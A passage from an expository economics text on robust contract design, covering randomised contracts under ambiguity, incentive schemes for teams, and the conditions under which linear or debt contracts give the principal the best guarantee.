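Choosing at random gains the principal nothing if she knows of a free action that is productive enough, because her best course is then to pay the agent almost nothing. Suppose that, besides honest work, she knows of a free action that yields 1.6. A tiny share then guarantees her about 1.6, and no lottery guarantees more. If the free action yields only 1.25, a tiny share is still the best single contract, but the lottery guarantees 1.53 as before. The agent gains too in that case, because he almost always draws a share well above zero and can earn something from the free action whatever else he can do.

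Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a principal who uses a lottery has no reason to draw again if she dislikes the result, because every share she might draw earns the same profit against the worst-case technology. No one therefore has to bind her to the outcome. This argument requires her to keep judging shares against that same technology after the draw. If she draws a share of 0.1 and then works out the worst case for that share alone, her profit in that case is zero, and she would rather offer the half share. Whether she should reconsider the worst case depends on how she thinks the uncertainty works.

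### Does a coin toss remove ambiguity?

Choosing the contract at random helps the principal only if Nature cannot react to the draw. Decision theorists debated this kind of assumption long before anyone applied it to contracts. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with known odds, whichever colour they must bet on. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and the max-min rule is a strong form of it.

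Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin toss removes the difficulty. Someone facing the unknown urn can bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whatever ball is drawn, their chance of winning is exactly one half, so the unknown urn is as good as the known one. The principal applies the same idea to the agent's unknown technology by choosing the share at random.

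Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, note that arguments of this type rely on the uncertainty being settled before the coin lands. If the coin lands first, the gambler has an ordinary bet on red, and its odds are still unknown. Saito (2011) builds a formal theory on this distinction. Randomising after the state of the world is settled protects the person whatever the state turns out to be, but randomising beforehand may protect them only until they learn the result of the randomisation. The standard framework, by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, includes an axiom called reversal of order, under which a person is indifferent between the two timings. Saito replaces it with a weaker axiom that lets people care about the timing.

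If Nature could choose the technology after seeing which share the principal had drawn, the lottery would guarantee only the average of what each share guarantees on its own. In the running example this is about 0.59, since the shares below 1/4 guarantee nothing, so the principal would do better with the half share, which guarantees 1. Kambhampati concedes that a principal who believes Nature moves after the draw cannot improve on the best single contract.

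Kambhampati and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that Nature moves first. If the principal is uncertain about a physical matter, such as which agent she is dealing with or what production methods exist, then a random draw made just before she presents the contract should not affect it. The agent's cunning alone does not undermine this reasoning. He may look for loopholes only after he sees his contract, but any he could find were already part of his technology and would have been available under any other contract. The assumption is weaker if she draws the contract early and advertises it, because different contracts may then attract different agents.

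Later axioms allow for both views. In *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, Saito (2014) uses a person's rankings of sets of options, rather than of single options, to derive how strongly the person believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty. As a rough illustration, suppose the principal puts probability q on Nature having moved before the draw and values the lottery at 1.53q + 0.59(1 − q). She prefers it to the half share if q is above about 0.44. She could do better still with a lottery that takes her doubt into account.

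Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, divide the uncertainty into two stages. Nature chooses a set of possible probability laws before the person acts, and picks one law from that set afterwards. Randomising hedges against the first choice but not the second, so it may remove only part of the ambiguity. A principal who thought this way about technologies would expect the gain from a lottery over contracts to lie between zero and the full amount.

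*Randomization and ambiguity perception*, by Akita and Nakamura, gives axioms for a person who avoids randomising in advance because it adds uncertain events to worry about without providing a hedge. In the contracting problem, a principal who always offers a half share has to worry only about what the agent might do at that share, while the lottery exposes her to his unknown options at every share up to 0.618. She may reasonably prefer the half share, even though the lottery has the higher guarantee under the formula.

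The evidence on how people treat such draws is mixed. Experimenters often ask subjects to make several choices and then pay them for one picked at random. This payment can hedge against ambiguity, but only if subjects consider all their choices together as a single problem. Results from Baillon and colleagues suggest that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects did this, and that the other half considered each choice on its own.

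## How should a team be paid when its joint possibilities are unknown?

An agent who works alone can hurt the principal only by choosing an action worth less to her than the one she hoped for, but two agents can also hurt each other. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) extend Carroll's problem to teams and find that a contract gives the principal a worthwhile guarantee only if all the team's members gain from the same results.

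### A game the principal knows only in part

Each agent chooses an action that nobody else sees and bears its cost. Together, the actions determine the probability of each outcome y, which is worth v(y) to the principal. The worst outcome is worth zero. The outcome may be a single number or a record of what each agent produced, in which case the principal can reward individual results. A contract specifies a nonnegative payment to each agent for every outcome.

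An agent's gain from an action now depends on what his colleagues do, so the agents are playing a game, which they know fully. The principal knows some of each agent's actions and what happens when everybody uses those. She does not know what happens when at least one agent does something she did not foresee. The agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing his action alone. If there are several, they play the one that is best for the principal. The guarantee is again her lowest expected profit over all games consistent with her knowledge.

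Dai and Toikka (2017) suggest the cabin crews of a large airline as an example. Each crew can see what the aircraft, the passengers and the weather allow, but describing all this to head office would be impractical, and head office needs a single pay scheme for all flights. The contract therefore depends only on the outcome. If the principal could also base pay on the agents' reports about their game, there would be an equilibrium in which they all reported truthfully, and her ignorance would no longer matter.

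### How colleagues can ruin a contract

Suppose the principal gives a bonus of 2 to whichever of two salespeople sells more, or 1 to each if they tie. Nature adds one action for each of them that takes no effort, such as claiming credit for the other's sales. A salesperson who uses this action wins against any action the principal knows about, but if both use it, they sell nothing.

If both agents keep to the known actions, at least one of them expects no more than 1 and can get 2 by switching to the hostile action. His colleague then earns nothing from the known actions and can get 1 by taking the hostile action too. So both take it, and the principal pays out 2 for no sales, which is worse for her than offering no pay.

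A tournament sets the agents directly against each other, but the same thing can happen under contracts that look harmless. Suppose two agents work on separate tasks. Each bears a cost of 1/2 and produces 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. Their total output has the same probabilities as in the running example, with an average of 4, and their total cost is again 1. The principal pays each agent half of his own output, so neither agent's pay comes at the other's expense. Each earns 1 on average, or 1/2 after his cost.

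Nature can still choose a game in which the agents' responses to each other lower the team's output. In the table, one agent at a time switches to a new zero-cost action.

| Move | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Average total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do the known work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| First agent switches | 0.7 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Second agent switches | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| First agent switches again | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
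| Second agent switches again | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| First agent switches again | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Second agent switches again | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each switch gives the agent who makes it a small gain, but from the third switch on, that gain is smaller than his colleague's loss. Nature makes every remaining combination so bad for both agents that neither can gain by going back. The last row is the only equilibrium, and with more actions Nature can bring output arbitrarily close to zero. The guarantee from these ordinary commissions is therefore zero.

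Nature can do this because any pair of average payments between 0 and 2 corresponds to some distribution of the two outputs. On a graph with one agent's pay on each axis, the possible pairs fill a square, which always contains a point that is slightly better for one agent and much worse for the other. The same argument works for any region with some area, although a narrow one requires more steps, and for a falling line like the tournament's.

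Only a rising line leaves Nature no room. Dai and Toikka accordingly define a contract that aligns the agents' interests as one whose payments all have the form

wᵢ(y) = bᵢ + dᵢ · t(y), with bᵢ, dᵢ and t(y) never negative.

Here t(y) is a single score for the whole team's result, bᵢ is agent i's fixed pay, and dᵢ is his reward for each point. A higher score never lowers anyone's pay. An equivalent definition is that no two agents ever rank two distributions of outcomes in opposite ways, although one may be indifferent where the other is not.

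Dai and Toikka prove that a misaligned contract never guarantees the principal more than she would get by paying nothing. The race to the bottom cannot start if the principal and the agents all know a costless way to reach the outcome that is best for every agent. But the agents would then be willing to do it without pay, so the contract wastes her money. If every productive action she knows about is costly to some agent, a misaligned contract guarantees her no profit.

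Even when the principal has excellent measures of what each agent produced, she should still combine them into one score for the team.

### Why the score should be the value of output

In a partnership, the agents divide everything they produce and nobody else adds or takes money, a condition called budget balance. The worst outcome is worth nothing, so each partner gets nothing when it occurs. Because all payments lie on a line that starts at zero and must add up to v(y), each partner gets a fixed fraction αᵢ of v(y). Sharing profits in fixed proportions is therefore the only budget-balanced way to align the partners' interests, and some division of this kind guarantees the largest surplus.

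If a principal keeps what the agents do not get, aligning the agents with one another settles only how they divide their total pay, which could still depend on output in some irregular way. Once each agent i has a fixed fraction αᵢ of it, total pay is a single payment that varies with the outcome, as in the problem with one agent. By the same support line argument, the principal can replace it with a fixed share β of output without lowering her guarantee. Agent i then receives αᵢβ of whatever the team produces, so his interests are aligned with hers as well as with his colleagues'.

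### What free-riding costs

Suppose the two agents in the example form a partnership and split their output equally. When both work, each gains 1.5.

The first partner might discover a free action that lowers average output by slightly less than 1. He saves his cost of 1/2 and bears only half the loss, so he takes it. If the second partner has a similar action, he takes it too. Output falls from 4 to about 2, and each partner's gain falls from 1.5 to about 1. Each ignored the half of the loss that fell on the other, which is the free-rider problem. An owner who worked alone would bear the whole loss, so no unknown action could lower his surplus.

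In general, a partner with share αᵢ will accept a loss of output of up to cᵢ/αᵢ to save a cost of cᵢ. The surplus that remains when everyone has done this is

E[v] − Σ cᵢ/αᵢ,

which is the average value of output minus each cost divided by that partner's share.

Nature cannot do worse than this, because the true game always has an equilibrium with a surplus of at least 2. To see why, call the expression P and calculate it for every combination of actions in that game. If one partner changes his action and the other does not, his payoff changes by αᵢ times the change in P. A combination that maximizes P is therefore an equilibrium, because neither partner can gain by changing his action alone. P equals 2 when both partners do the known work, and unknown actions only add combinations, so its maximum is at least 2. The true surplus is never below P, because P divides each cost by a share that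 is at most 1.

The shares that make Σ cᵢ/αᵢ smallest are proportional to the square roots of the costs, and the sum is then (Σ√cᵢ)². If one partner's work cost 0.8 and the other's 0.2, they should split output two to one, which would guarantee 4 − 1.8 = 2.2. This gives the exact condition for a team to have a positive guarantee. The principal must know of some combination of actions for which

E[v] > (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

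With one agent, the condition only requires the known work to be worth more than it costs, but it becomes stricter with more agents. Suppose a job yields 4 at a total cost of 1, split equally among n people, and produces nothing if any of them is missing. The right-hand side of the condition is then n, so the guarantee disappears once the job takes four people, although the surplus is still 3.

The same condition applies when a principal keeps the profit. She can treat the team as one agent whose work costs (Σ√cᵢ)², which gives a guarantee of

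(√E[v] − Σ√cᵢ)²,

and she should pay out a share β = Σ√cᵢ/√E[v]. In the example with two agents, this comes to about 0.71 of output, or 0.35 each, and guarantees her 0.34. One agent who did the same work for the same total cost would guarantee her 1.

The principal can do better by giving one agent half of the output and the other nothing, so that only the first works. The known output is then 2 at a cost of 1/2, and her guarantee is 0.5. In this example, the loss from free-riding is greater than what the second agent adds.

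### Drawing the team's share at random

The team also responds to a lottery much as a single agent would. Suppose the principal fixes each agent's share αᵢ of the pot and draws β at random. At each β there is an equilibrium that maximises βE[v] − Σ cᵢ/αᵢ, so the principal can treat the team as one agent who chooses among all combinations of actions and has a cost of Σ cᵢ/αᵢ. Kambhampati and colleagues' argument for one agent therefore carries over, and so does the form of the best lottery.

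With equal division, the two agents are equivalent to a single agent whose cost of work is 2. The best lottery draws shares up to about 0.81 and raises the principal's guarantee from 0.34 to 0.75. If she pays only one of the agents, a lottery raises her guarantee from 0.5 to 0.76, so free-riding lowers it by much less when she can randomise.

### Agents who cannot affect each other

Dai and Toikka concede that linear pay for every team is "obviously empirically false" as a prediction. They suggest that a principal who could rule out some games would be less restricted in her choice of contracts. For instance, she might know that each agent works on his own task and cannot help or sabotage the others.

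The classical theory recommends paying two agents separately if their results are statistically independent and neither can influence the other's. By the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell developed in 1979, an agent's pay should depend on a signal only if the principal can learn something from it about what the agent did. Under these conditions, the principal learns nothing about one agent's effort from the other's success.

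Firms do not always follow this advice. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, cites a study by Daniel Rees and colleagues of 3,795 salespeople at one company. The salespeople worked alone, but 3,287 of them had contracts that tied part of their pay to their group's sales. Other explanations are possible, such as peer pressure, which the study could not rule out. Kambhampati shows that even without these, a principal who worries about unknown actions would have a reason to link the salespeople's pay.

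In Kambhampati's model, each agent's unknown actions can be anything, as in Carroll's, but they affect only that agent's output. If all the known actions are costly, some contract that links the agents' pay always guarantees the principal strictly more than any contract that bases each agent's pay only on his own output. Kambhampati proves this with a contract that pays each agent a share of his own output, where the share rises with the average output of his colleagues.

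The example shows how linking the agents' pay helps. Under separate pay, the principal gives each agent half of his own output, or 2 for a success. In the worst case, each agent takes a free action that succeeds with probability just above 1/4, which leaves her 1 in total. Suppose she instead pays an agent 1 for a success if his colleague fails and 3 if his colleague succeeds. While the colleague does the known work and succeeds half the time, a success is still worth 2 on average. The agent therefore has the same reason to work, and a free action must still succeed more than 1/4 of the time to tempt him.

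But if both agents take the free action, each success pays only 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5 on average, because the colleague now succeeds less often. The principal earns 1.25, compared with 1 under separate pay. She pays the agents less in the situation that worried her, without weakening their incentive to avoid it.

This calculation allows for only one unknown action, and with more of them the link has a drawback. When his colleague succeeds less often, an agent's own success is worth less to him, so he will accept an action that is less costly and even less productive. His colleague then reasons in the same way. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, derives the outcome of this process when the agents have the same actions and Nature can supply many actions with gradually falling costs. At each step, an agent's chance of success falls by the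 cost he saves divided by what a success currently pays him.

In the example, a success pays 1 + 2p when the colleague succeeds with probability p. As the agents save their whole cost of 1/2, p + p² falls by 1/2, from 3/4 to 1/4. The probability of success ends at about 0.207, and the principal's guarantee is 1.07. Free-riding removes most of the gain from linking the agents' pay, but the contract is still better than separate pay.

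A stronger link between each agent's pay and the other's success can badly hurt the principal. In Kambhampati's example, the known work always succeeds and costs a quarter of what a success is worth, and the principal pays each agent half the value of a success only if both succeed. One unknown action can lower the probability of success to 1/2, two can lower it to 5/12, and a long series of them lowers it to zero. His proof therefore relies on a mild link.

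He shows that when two agents have the same actions and each can only succeed or fail, every best symmetric contract pays nothing for failure and pays more for a success when the colleague also succeeds. By his formula, the best such contract in the example pays an agent about 1.04 for succeeding alone and 3.43 if both succeed, and it guarantees about 1.15. No one has worked out the exact form of the best contract when more levels of output are possible.

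Suppose a contract pays an agent more for succeeding when his colleague fails. If both agents shirk, an agent who succeeds is more likely to have a colleague who failed, so the principal pays more per success on average when the team is doing badly. Kambhampati proves that in the symmetric setting such a contract never guarantees the principal more than the best contract that pays each agent only for his own result.

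### Which restriction makes the difference

Under both theories, agents should gain from each other's success, but the recommended contracts differ. The table shows the principal's guarantee under each of four contracts in the two-agent example.

| Contract | Unknown actions may affect both outputs | Agents known to be identical and independent |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of his own output | 0 | 1 |
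| Each gets 35% of total output | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| One gets half of total output, the other nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each gets 1 for a lone success, or 3 if both succeed | 0 | 1.07 |

The first and last contracts depend on independence. Without it, Nature can choose a game under either contract in which one agent gains at the other's expense, and the race to the bottom follows. Kambhampati excludes those games by assuming that no agent can change the distribution of another's output. The assumption does not help the two contracts based on total output, because an agent can bring about their worst case just by doing less himself.

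Independence also explains why the best contract is no longer linear. Suppose an agent's pay includes a fixed fraction of his colleague's output. He cannot influence that output, so the principal can remove this part of his pay without changing anyone's behaviour, which leaves separate pay. Kambhampati uses this argument to show that no contract that pays each agent fixed fractions of the two outputs can have a higher guarantee than the best separate pay. Linking an agent's pay to a colleague's output helps only if the colleague's success changes how much the agent's own success is worth, as it does when 1 becomes 3, and a linear contract cannot do this.

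To use the linked contract, the principal has to be sure that the agents' work is independent. If one salesperson can take over another's customers, the principal's guarantee falls from 1.07 to zero. If she instead gives one agent half of total output, she is guaranteed 0.5 whether or not their work is independent.

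## Which kinds of ignorance lead to a linear contract?

If the principal knows that two agents cannot affect each other's output, a nonlinear contract is better than separate shares. But the principal could know many other things about the unknown actions, and a fixed share would still be best.

### How unsure the principal has to be

With one agent, a single unknown action is enough for Carroll's result, as long as it need not resemble the known ones. Suppose instead that every unknown action in the running example must be close to either honest work or idleness, with its cost and each of its probabilities within 0.01 of the original. This rules out the free action yielding just over 2 that limits the half share's guarantee to 1. A share of 0.3 would then guarantee the principal about 2.8, because honest work earns the agent 0.2 and no action resembling idleness could earn him more than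 0.04.

But she does not need to be sure of any particular action. Suppose she knows that the agent can do one of two jobs, but not which. One yields 4 on average and costs 1, and the other yields 6.25 and costs 2.25. If she knew which job it was, she could guarantee herself 1. Since she doesn't, her best contract gives the agent 5/9 of the output, which earns him 1.22 after costs from either job and guarantees her 0.98. Carroll's argument uses only the least that the agent could be sure of earning, and the principal can work that out from a list of possibilities as well as from a known technology.

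### Minimum costs and extra measurements

Carroll's basic model lets the agent produce large amounts for free, which is unrealistic. His Theorem 2 therefore assumes the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output. If this minimum cost is convex, meaning each further unit of output raises it by at least as much as the last, a linear contract is still best.

In the running example, suppose that an action with average output m must cost at least m²/32. The half share is still the best contract, but the least productive action that can tempt the agent away from honest work now yields 2.34 on average instead of 2, so the guarantee rises from 1 to 1.17.

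The proof again uses a straight line, this time between two regions of the graph of average output against average pay. One region contains every pair that the contract makes possible. The other contains the pairs that the agent would prefer to the known work and that would leave the principal with less than her guarantee. The two regions cannot overlap, by the definition of the guarantee, and the second region is convex because the minimum cost is convex. A line can therefore separate them, and that line gives the new contract.

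The theorem also covers a principal who observes other things besides output, such as the number of customers a salesperson visits. Write these observations as z₁ to zₖ, with output as z₁, and let the minimum cost depend on the average of each. Carroll shows that some contract of the form

w(z) = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ + β

has the highest guarantee. The principal pays a fixed rate for each thing she measures.

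One of these observations can be the square of output. This matters if steady output is known to be costly while a gamble with the same average might be cheap, because the minimum cost then depends on the average of y² as well as the average of y. Carroll gives an example of this kind, in which the principal observes only output, and the best contract is quadratic:

w(y) = α₁y + α₂y² + β.

A negative α₂ makes gambling less attractive to the agent. For instance, a contract that pays 0.8y − 0.05y² gives him 2.4 for a guaranteed output of 4, but 1.6 on average for an even chance of 8 or 0. A contract that pays half of output would give him 2 on average in both cases.

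### Richness and Responsiveness

Walton and Carroll ask what these models have in common. They start from the set of possible responses to a contract, without modeling the agent's actions or costs. For each contract w, the set Φ(w) contains every distribution of output that the principal thinks might result from offering w. Her guarantee is the lowest expected value of output minus pay, y − w(y), among these distributions. In the running example, a bonus of 6 for an output of 8 could lead to any distribution in which 8 has a probability above 1/12.

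In Walton and Carroll's model, the counterparty may be one agent or a whole organisation. Their theorem uses two properties of Φ.

Richness, for a given contract, means that if the counterparty might produce some distribution of output, it might also produce any other distribution that has the same average output and pays it at least as much under that contract. The principal therefore has to expect the highest average payment possible for a given average output.

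Suppose the counterparty would not produce some distribution F under the old contract. Responsiveness requires that he also not produce F under a new contract that pays, on average, no more than the old one for F and at least as much for every distribution he might have produced under the old one. A single agent who maximises his expected payoff always satisfies this condition, because he already preferred something else to F, and the change has made F no more attractive and the alternative no less attractive.

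When both properties hold, some linear contract does at least as well as any given contract. For example, the worst case for the bonus of 6 is a gamble that yields 2/3 on average and pays the agent 1/2, which is three quarters of the output. No possible response gives him a larger fraction, so a 3/4 share pays him at least as much as the bonus for each one.

Any gamble between 0 and 8 that yields less than 2/3 on average pays the agent the same under the bonus and the share. He would not have taken it under the bonus, so by Responsiveness he will not take it under the share. Under the share, every other distribution with the same average output pays him the same as the gamble. By Richness, if any of them were a possible response, the gamble would be too, so none of them is. Average output under the share is therefore at least 2/3. The principal keeps a quarter of it, which is at least 1/6,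 the guarantee of the bonus.

This is weaker than the guarantee of 2/3 that we found earlier for the same share, but the argument does not depend on effort, costs or the number of people who do the work. It therefore applies to any organisation with the two properties.

Neither property is enough by itself to guarantee a linear contract. If the principal knows everything the agent can do, Responsiveness holds but Richness fails, and the best contract is usually a finely tuned textbook one. Richness alone does not restrict how responses change when the contract changes.

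### When a supervisor hires the agent

Principals often cannot contract directly with the person who does the work. A government office may sign a contract with a supplier's representative, who then has to motivate the supplier's workers. Walton and Carroll model this as a chain in which the principal pays a supervisor according to output, and the supervisor offers the agent a contract of the same kind. The principal knows only some of the agent's actions. What matters is how much the supervisor knows, and Walton and Carroll consider three possibilities:

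- a fully informed supervisor knows everything the agent can do;
- a partly informed supervisor may know of actions that the principal doesn't, but suspects that there are more, and so maximises a guarantee just as the principal does;
- an equally ignorant supervisor knows exactly what the principal knows, and also maximises a guarantee.

Walton and Carroll show why a supervisor and an agent cannot be treated as a single agent with higher costs. In a version of their example that fits the running one, the principal gives a fully informed supervisor half of output, and the agent has an extra free action that gives the same results as honest work 30% of the time and otherwise yields nothing. To get honest work, the supervisor must pay the agent about 1.43 on average, because the agent could collect 30% of that pay by taking the free action. That leaves the supervisor 0.57, but he would keep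 0.6 by paying the agent nothing and letting him take the free action.

An agent who worked directly for the principal at a half share would ignore the free action, because it would earn him 0.6 while the known work would earn him 1. Unknown actions can therefore do damage in a hierarchy that they cannot do in a direct relationship, by raising the cost of motivating the known work.

A linear contract is still best for the principal when the supervisor is fully or partly informed. This is surprising in the partly informed case, because a supervisor who plans for the worst does not maximise an expected payoff. The result holds because Responsiveness applies to the whole set of possible responses. Walton and Carroll show that a distribution is a possible response only if it could arise when the supervisor knows that the agent can produce it for free, and so pays the agent nothing. The supervisor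 then faces no uncertainty about the result and chooses as an ordinary maximiser would.

The formulas in their paper give these results for the running example:

| Who hires the agent | Best share of output for the principal to offer | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The principal herself | 0.50 | 1 |
| An equally ignorant supervisor | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| A fully informed supervisor | 0.57 | 0.39 |
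| A partly informed supervisor | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The principal's guarantee is highest with the supervisor who knows least, because the principal can predict what that supervisor will offer the agent. A partly informed supervisor is the most dangerous, because fear of unknown actions makes the supervisor expect little from honest work and so be willing to settle for a very unproductive free action.

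### How an equally ignorant supervisor breaks the rule

The best share in the table for an equally ignorant supervisor is linear, but Responsiveness can fail in that model when the principal knows of more than one productive action. In Walton and Carroll's example, the agent can produce 105 at a cost of 50, produce 75 at a cost of 32, or do nothing.

The best linear contract gives the supervisor two thirds of output, which is 70 for an output of 105 and 50 for an output of 75. The supervisor then faces the same problem as Carroll's principal, with these payments in place of output, and bases the agent's contract on the action with the higher value of √payment − √cost. This is the action that produces 75, with a value of 1.41 against 1.30. The supervisor passes on 80% of the payments, which leaves the agent 8 after his costs. The agent may therefore take any free action that brings the supervisor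 at least 10 on average, which corresponds to an output of at least 15. The principal keeps a third of output, so the guarantee is 5.

Suppose the principal instead pays 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for any other output. The supervisor then has to aim for 105 and passes on about 85% of the payment. To tempt the agent, a free action must now be better, bringing the supervisor at least 10.84 on average. The principal's guarantee rises to 5.42, more than any linear contract can give her.

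This violates Responsiveness. Consider a gamble that yields 105 with probability 0.15 and 0 otherwise. Both contracts would pay the supervisor 10.5 for it on average, so it is a possible response to the linear contract but not to the nonlinear one. Switching from the nonlinear contract to the linear one makes no response less rewarding for the supervisor, yet it makes the gamble possible. This happens because paying the supervisor for an output of 75 reduces the share that the supervisor offers the agent.

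The same trick would not work with a better-informed supervisor, who might know of an action that occasionally yields 105 and otherwise yields nothing. The principal's contract would not discourage the supervisor from taking that action. The trick fails even if the supervisor might know of only one such action.

Walton and Carroll also prove a converse, which shows that examples like this are not isolated. Suppose a supplier can make several goods and a contract sets a price for each. The supplier's behaviour depends only on these prices, not on what the goods are worth to the principal. A linear contract sets the prices in proportion to those values. Under a slightly stronger form of Richness, if Responsiveness fails between two contracts, then for some values of the goods a nonlinear contract is strictly better than every linear one.

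To prove this, they take the contract that allows the bad response and choose values proportional to its prices, which makes it linear. They then scale the values so that this contract is the best linear one. The other contract has a higher guarantee because it excludes the bad response. The theorem leaves aside contracts that no principal would use because scaling all their payments up or down would always improve the guarantee.

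Under the converse, linear contracts fail for some values, but they may still be best for others. In the running example, the principal knows of only one productive action, so an equally ignorant supervisor has no other action to aim for. Nature can respond to any contract with a diluted version of honest work, and a share that pays the same for honest work does at least as well as that contract. The share of 0.53 is therefore the best contract of any kind.

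### Knowing the averages but not the odds

So far, the principal has been unsure what the agent can do. She might instead know all his actions, their costs and their average outputs, but not the probability of each output. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, prove that a linear contract again has the highest guarantee.

In the running example, suppose the principal knows that the agent can either work, which yields 4 on average and costs him 1, or do nothing. A bonus of 4 for an output of 8 guarantees her nothing, because work might yield 4 every time, and the agent would then never earn the bonus. A quarter share pays the agent 1 on average for working and leaves the principal 3 on average, however output is distributed.

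The general argument is short in the version that Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives. Take any contract and suppose that every action either yields the highest possible output or yields nothing, with whatever odds give the right average. The contract's average payments are then the same as those of the straight line through its payments at the two extremes, so the agent makes the same choice under both. The line's payments depend only on the averages, and the principal earns the same from it whatever the odds. Her guarantee from the original contract therefore cannot be higher. Removing any payment for zero output leaves a linear contract. (If the original pays less at the top than at the bottom, she would do at least as well by paying nothing.)

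This model has both of Walton and Carroll's properties. It is rich because any distribution with the right average might be the true one, and responsive because a single agent who knows the true odds makes the choice. But in the example it justifies the 1/4 share that suits a fully informed principal, rather than the 1/2 share that protects her against unknown actions.

The result also depends on the principal and the agent agreeing about how likely each output is at each level of effort. Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, studies a principal who has her own beliefs about these odds but does not know the agent's. In one example, output can be anything from 0 to 160, and low, medium and high effort cost the agent 0, 5 and 20. The principal is certain that these effort levels yield exactly 40, 80 and 120. The agent agrees that these are the average outputs but may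 hold any beliefs about the odds consistent with them.

The best contract pays the agent whatever he produces above 80. He will never choose low effort, and the principal expects to keep 80 from either of the others. The best linear contract would leave her only 75. If she also doubted her own view of the odds, the nonlinear contract would look much worse. Medium effort might yield 160 half the time and nothing otherwise, so she would pay 40 on average and keep 40. Rosenthal shows that linear contracts become best again, even for a principal who trusts her own view, if the range of possible outputs is wide enough. In his example, raising the maximum output from 160 to 250 is sufficient.

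Zuo extends the known-average model to an agent who divides his effort between several tasks. The principal sees a noisy measure of each task, and Zuo's main result is that some contract paying a fixed rate for each measure has the highest guarantee. For any given contract, Zuo first works out the most it could pay on average, under any odds, for each mix of effort. He then finds the mix that maximises this amount minus the agent's cost. A flat surface that touches these highest average payments from above at that mix defines a contract that is linear apart from a constant, and the agent chooses the same mix under it. The original contract's guarantee cannot be higher than the new one's, because under some odds the original leads to the same mix at the same average pay. The rate for each task equals the agent's marginal cost of effort on that task. Unlike the payments in Walton and Carroll's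 theorem, the rates need not be proportional to what each task is worth to the principal.

### Several principals, several agents, or a principal who also works

In common agency, several principals pay the same agent, as when several manufacturers use one sales representative. Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2024) extended Carroll's uncertainty about the agent's actions to this setting. Zuo instead assumes that each principal is uncertain about the odds. He shows that for any set of contracts the principals might offer, there is a set of contracts, each linear apart from a constant, that gives every principal at least as good a guarantee.

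This does not show that the principals would settle on such contracts, since each might prefer to change hers given what the others offer. Zuo proves that a stable set of linear contracts exists under further assumptions, including that the agent's cost grows as a fixed power of his effort. The principals then free-ride on each other. Suppose effort a costs the agent a²/2 and creates value a. A single principal would offer half the output and get an effort of 1/2. Two principals who each receive half the value would each offer 1/6 of the output, and effort would fall to 1/3.

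In Zuo's result for teams, the agents are the ones who lack information. They know only the average output for each combination of efforts, and Zuo looks for efforts that would be an equilibrium whatever the odds of each output level. He assumes that output is zero if any agent does nothing. If any agent's pay is not a linear function of output plus a constant, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to do nothing. Under a nonlinear contract, two almost identical levels of effort could have very different odds and therefore very different average pay, so an agent can always imagine odds under which a tiny change would be worthwhile. This test is demanding, because agents who knew the true odds, or were willing to guess them, might well work under a nonlinear contract.

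Finally, the principal may contribute to the output herself, as a franchisor does by maintaining the brand. Carroll and Bolte, in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023), find that a linear contract is again best when she does not know what the agent can do. This holds even without limited liability. Selling the firm to the agent would normally solve her problem in that case, but here it would leave her no reason to do her own part.

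## What replaces the linear contract when the principal can rule some actions out?

A principal who knows the trade may be able to rule out some of the actions that limit the half share's guarantee to 1 in the running example. For instance, she may be sure that nobody could do the job so badly that it nearly always fails. Ruling out actions never lowers a contract's guarantee, but it helps some contracts more than others, so a fixed share may no longer be best. Kambhampati and colleagues list six papers in which the best single contract is not linear, including Rosenthal's *Robust Incentives for Risk* (2023).

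### A floor under the agent's output

Suppose the principal is sure that every action except doing nothing yields 4 or 8 at least half of the time. Honest work meets this standard, since it succeeds three quarters of the time. Besides the two fixed shares in the table, she could offer a debt contract, under which she takes the first 4 of any output and the agent keeps the rest.

| Contract | Pay for 4 | Pay for 8 | Guarantee if any action is possible | Guarantee if actions succeed at least half the time |
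|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half share | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter share | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Debt | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The restriction does not raise the half share's guarantee, because the agent can still abandon honest work for an action that yields 4 just over half of the time. The quarter share's guarantee rises to 1.5, because any free action the agent takes now yields at least 2 on average and the principal keeps three quarters of it. No other fixed share guarantees more.

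Under the debt contract, the principal receives 4 whenever the agent produces anything, which happens at least half of the time. The agent's expected pay for honest work then just covers his cost, so he is indifferent between working and idling. If the principal does not want to rely on him to choose work, she can pay 4.1 for an output of 8, which lowers her guarantee only from 2 to 1.95.

No contract guarantees the principal more than 2. To get any work, she has to pay at least 4 for an output of 8, or a positive amount for an output of 4. If she pays at least 4 for an output of 8, the agent may also have a free action that yields 8 half of the time. If she pays less than that, the agent may have a free action that yields 4 half of the time. Either way, she is left with at most 2 on average.

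The debt contract replaces the linear contract only if the restriction is strong enough. If unknown actions must succeed with probability at least q, the debt contract guarantees 4q. The half share is the best contract of any kind when q is below 1/4, and the debt contract is best when q is above 1/4.

### Debt, equity and the mixtures between them

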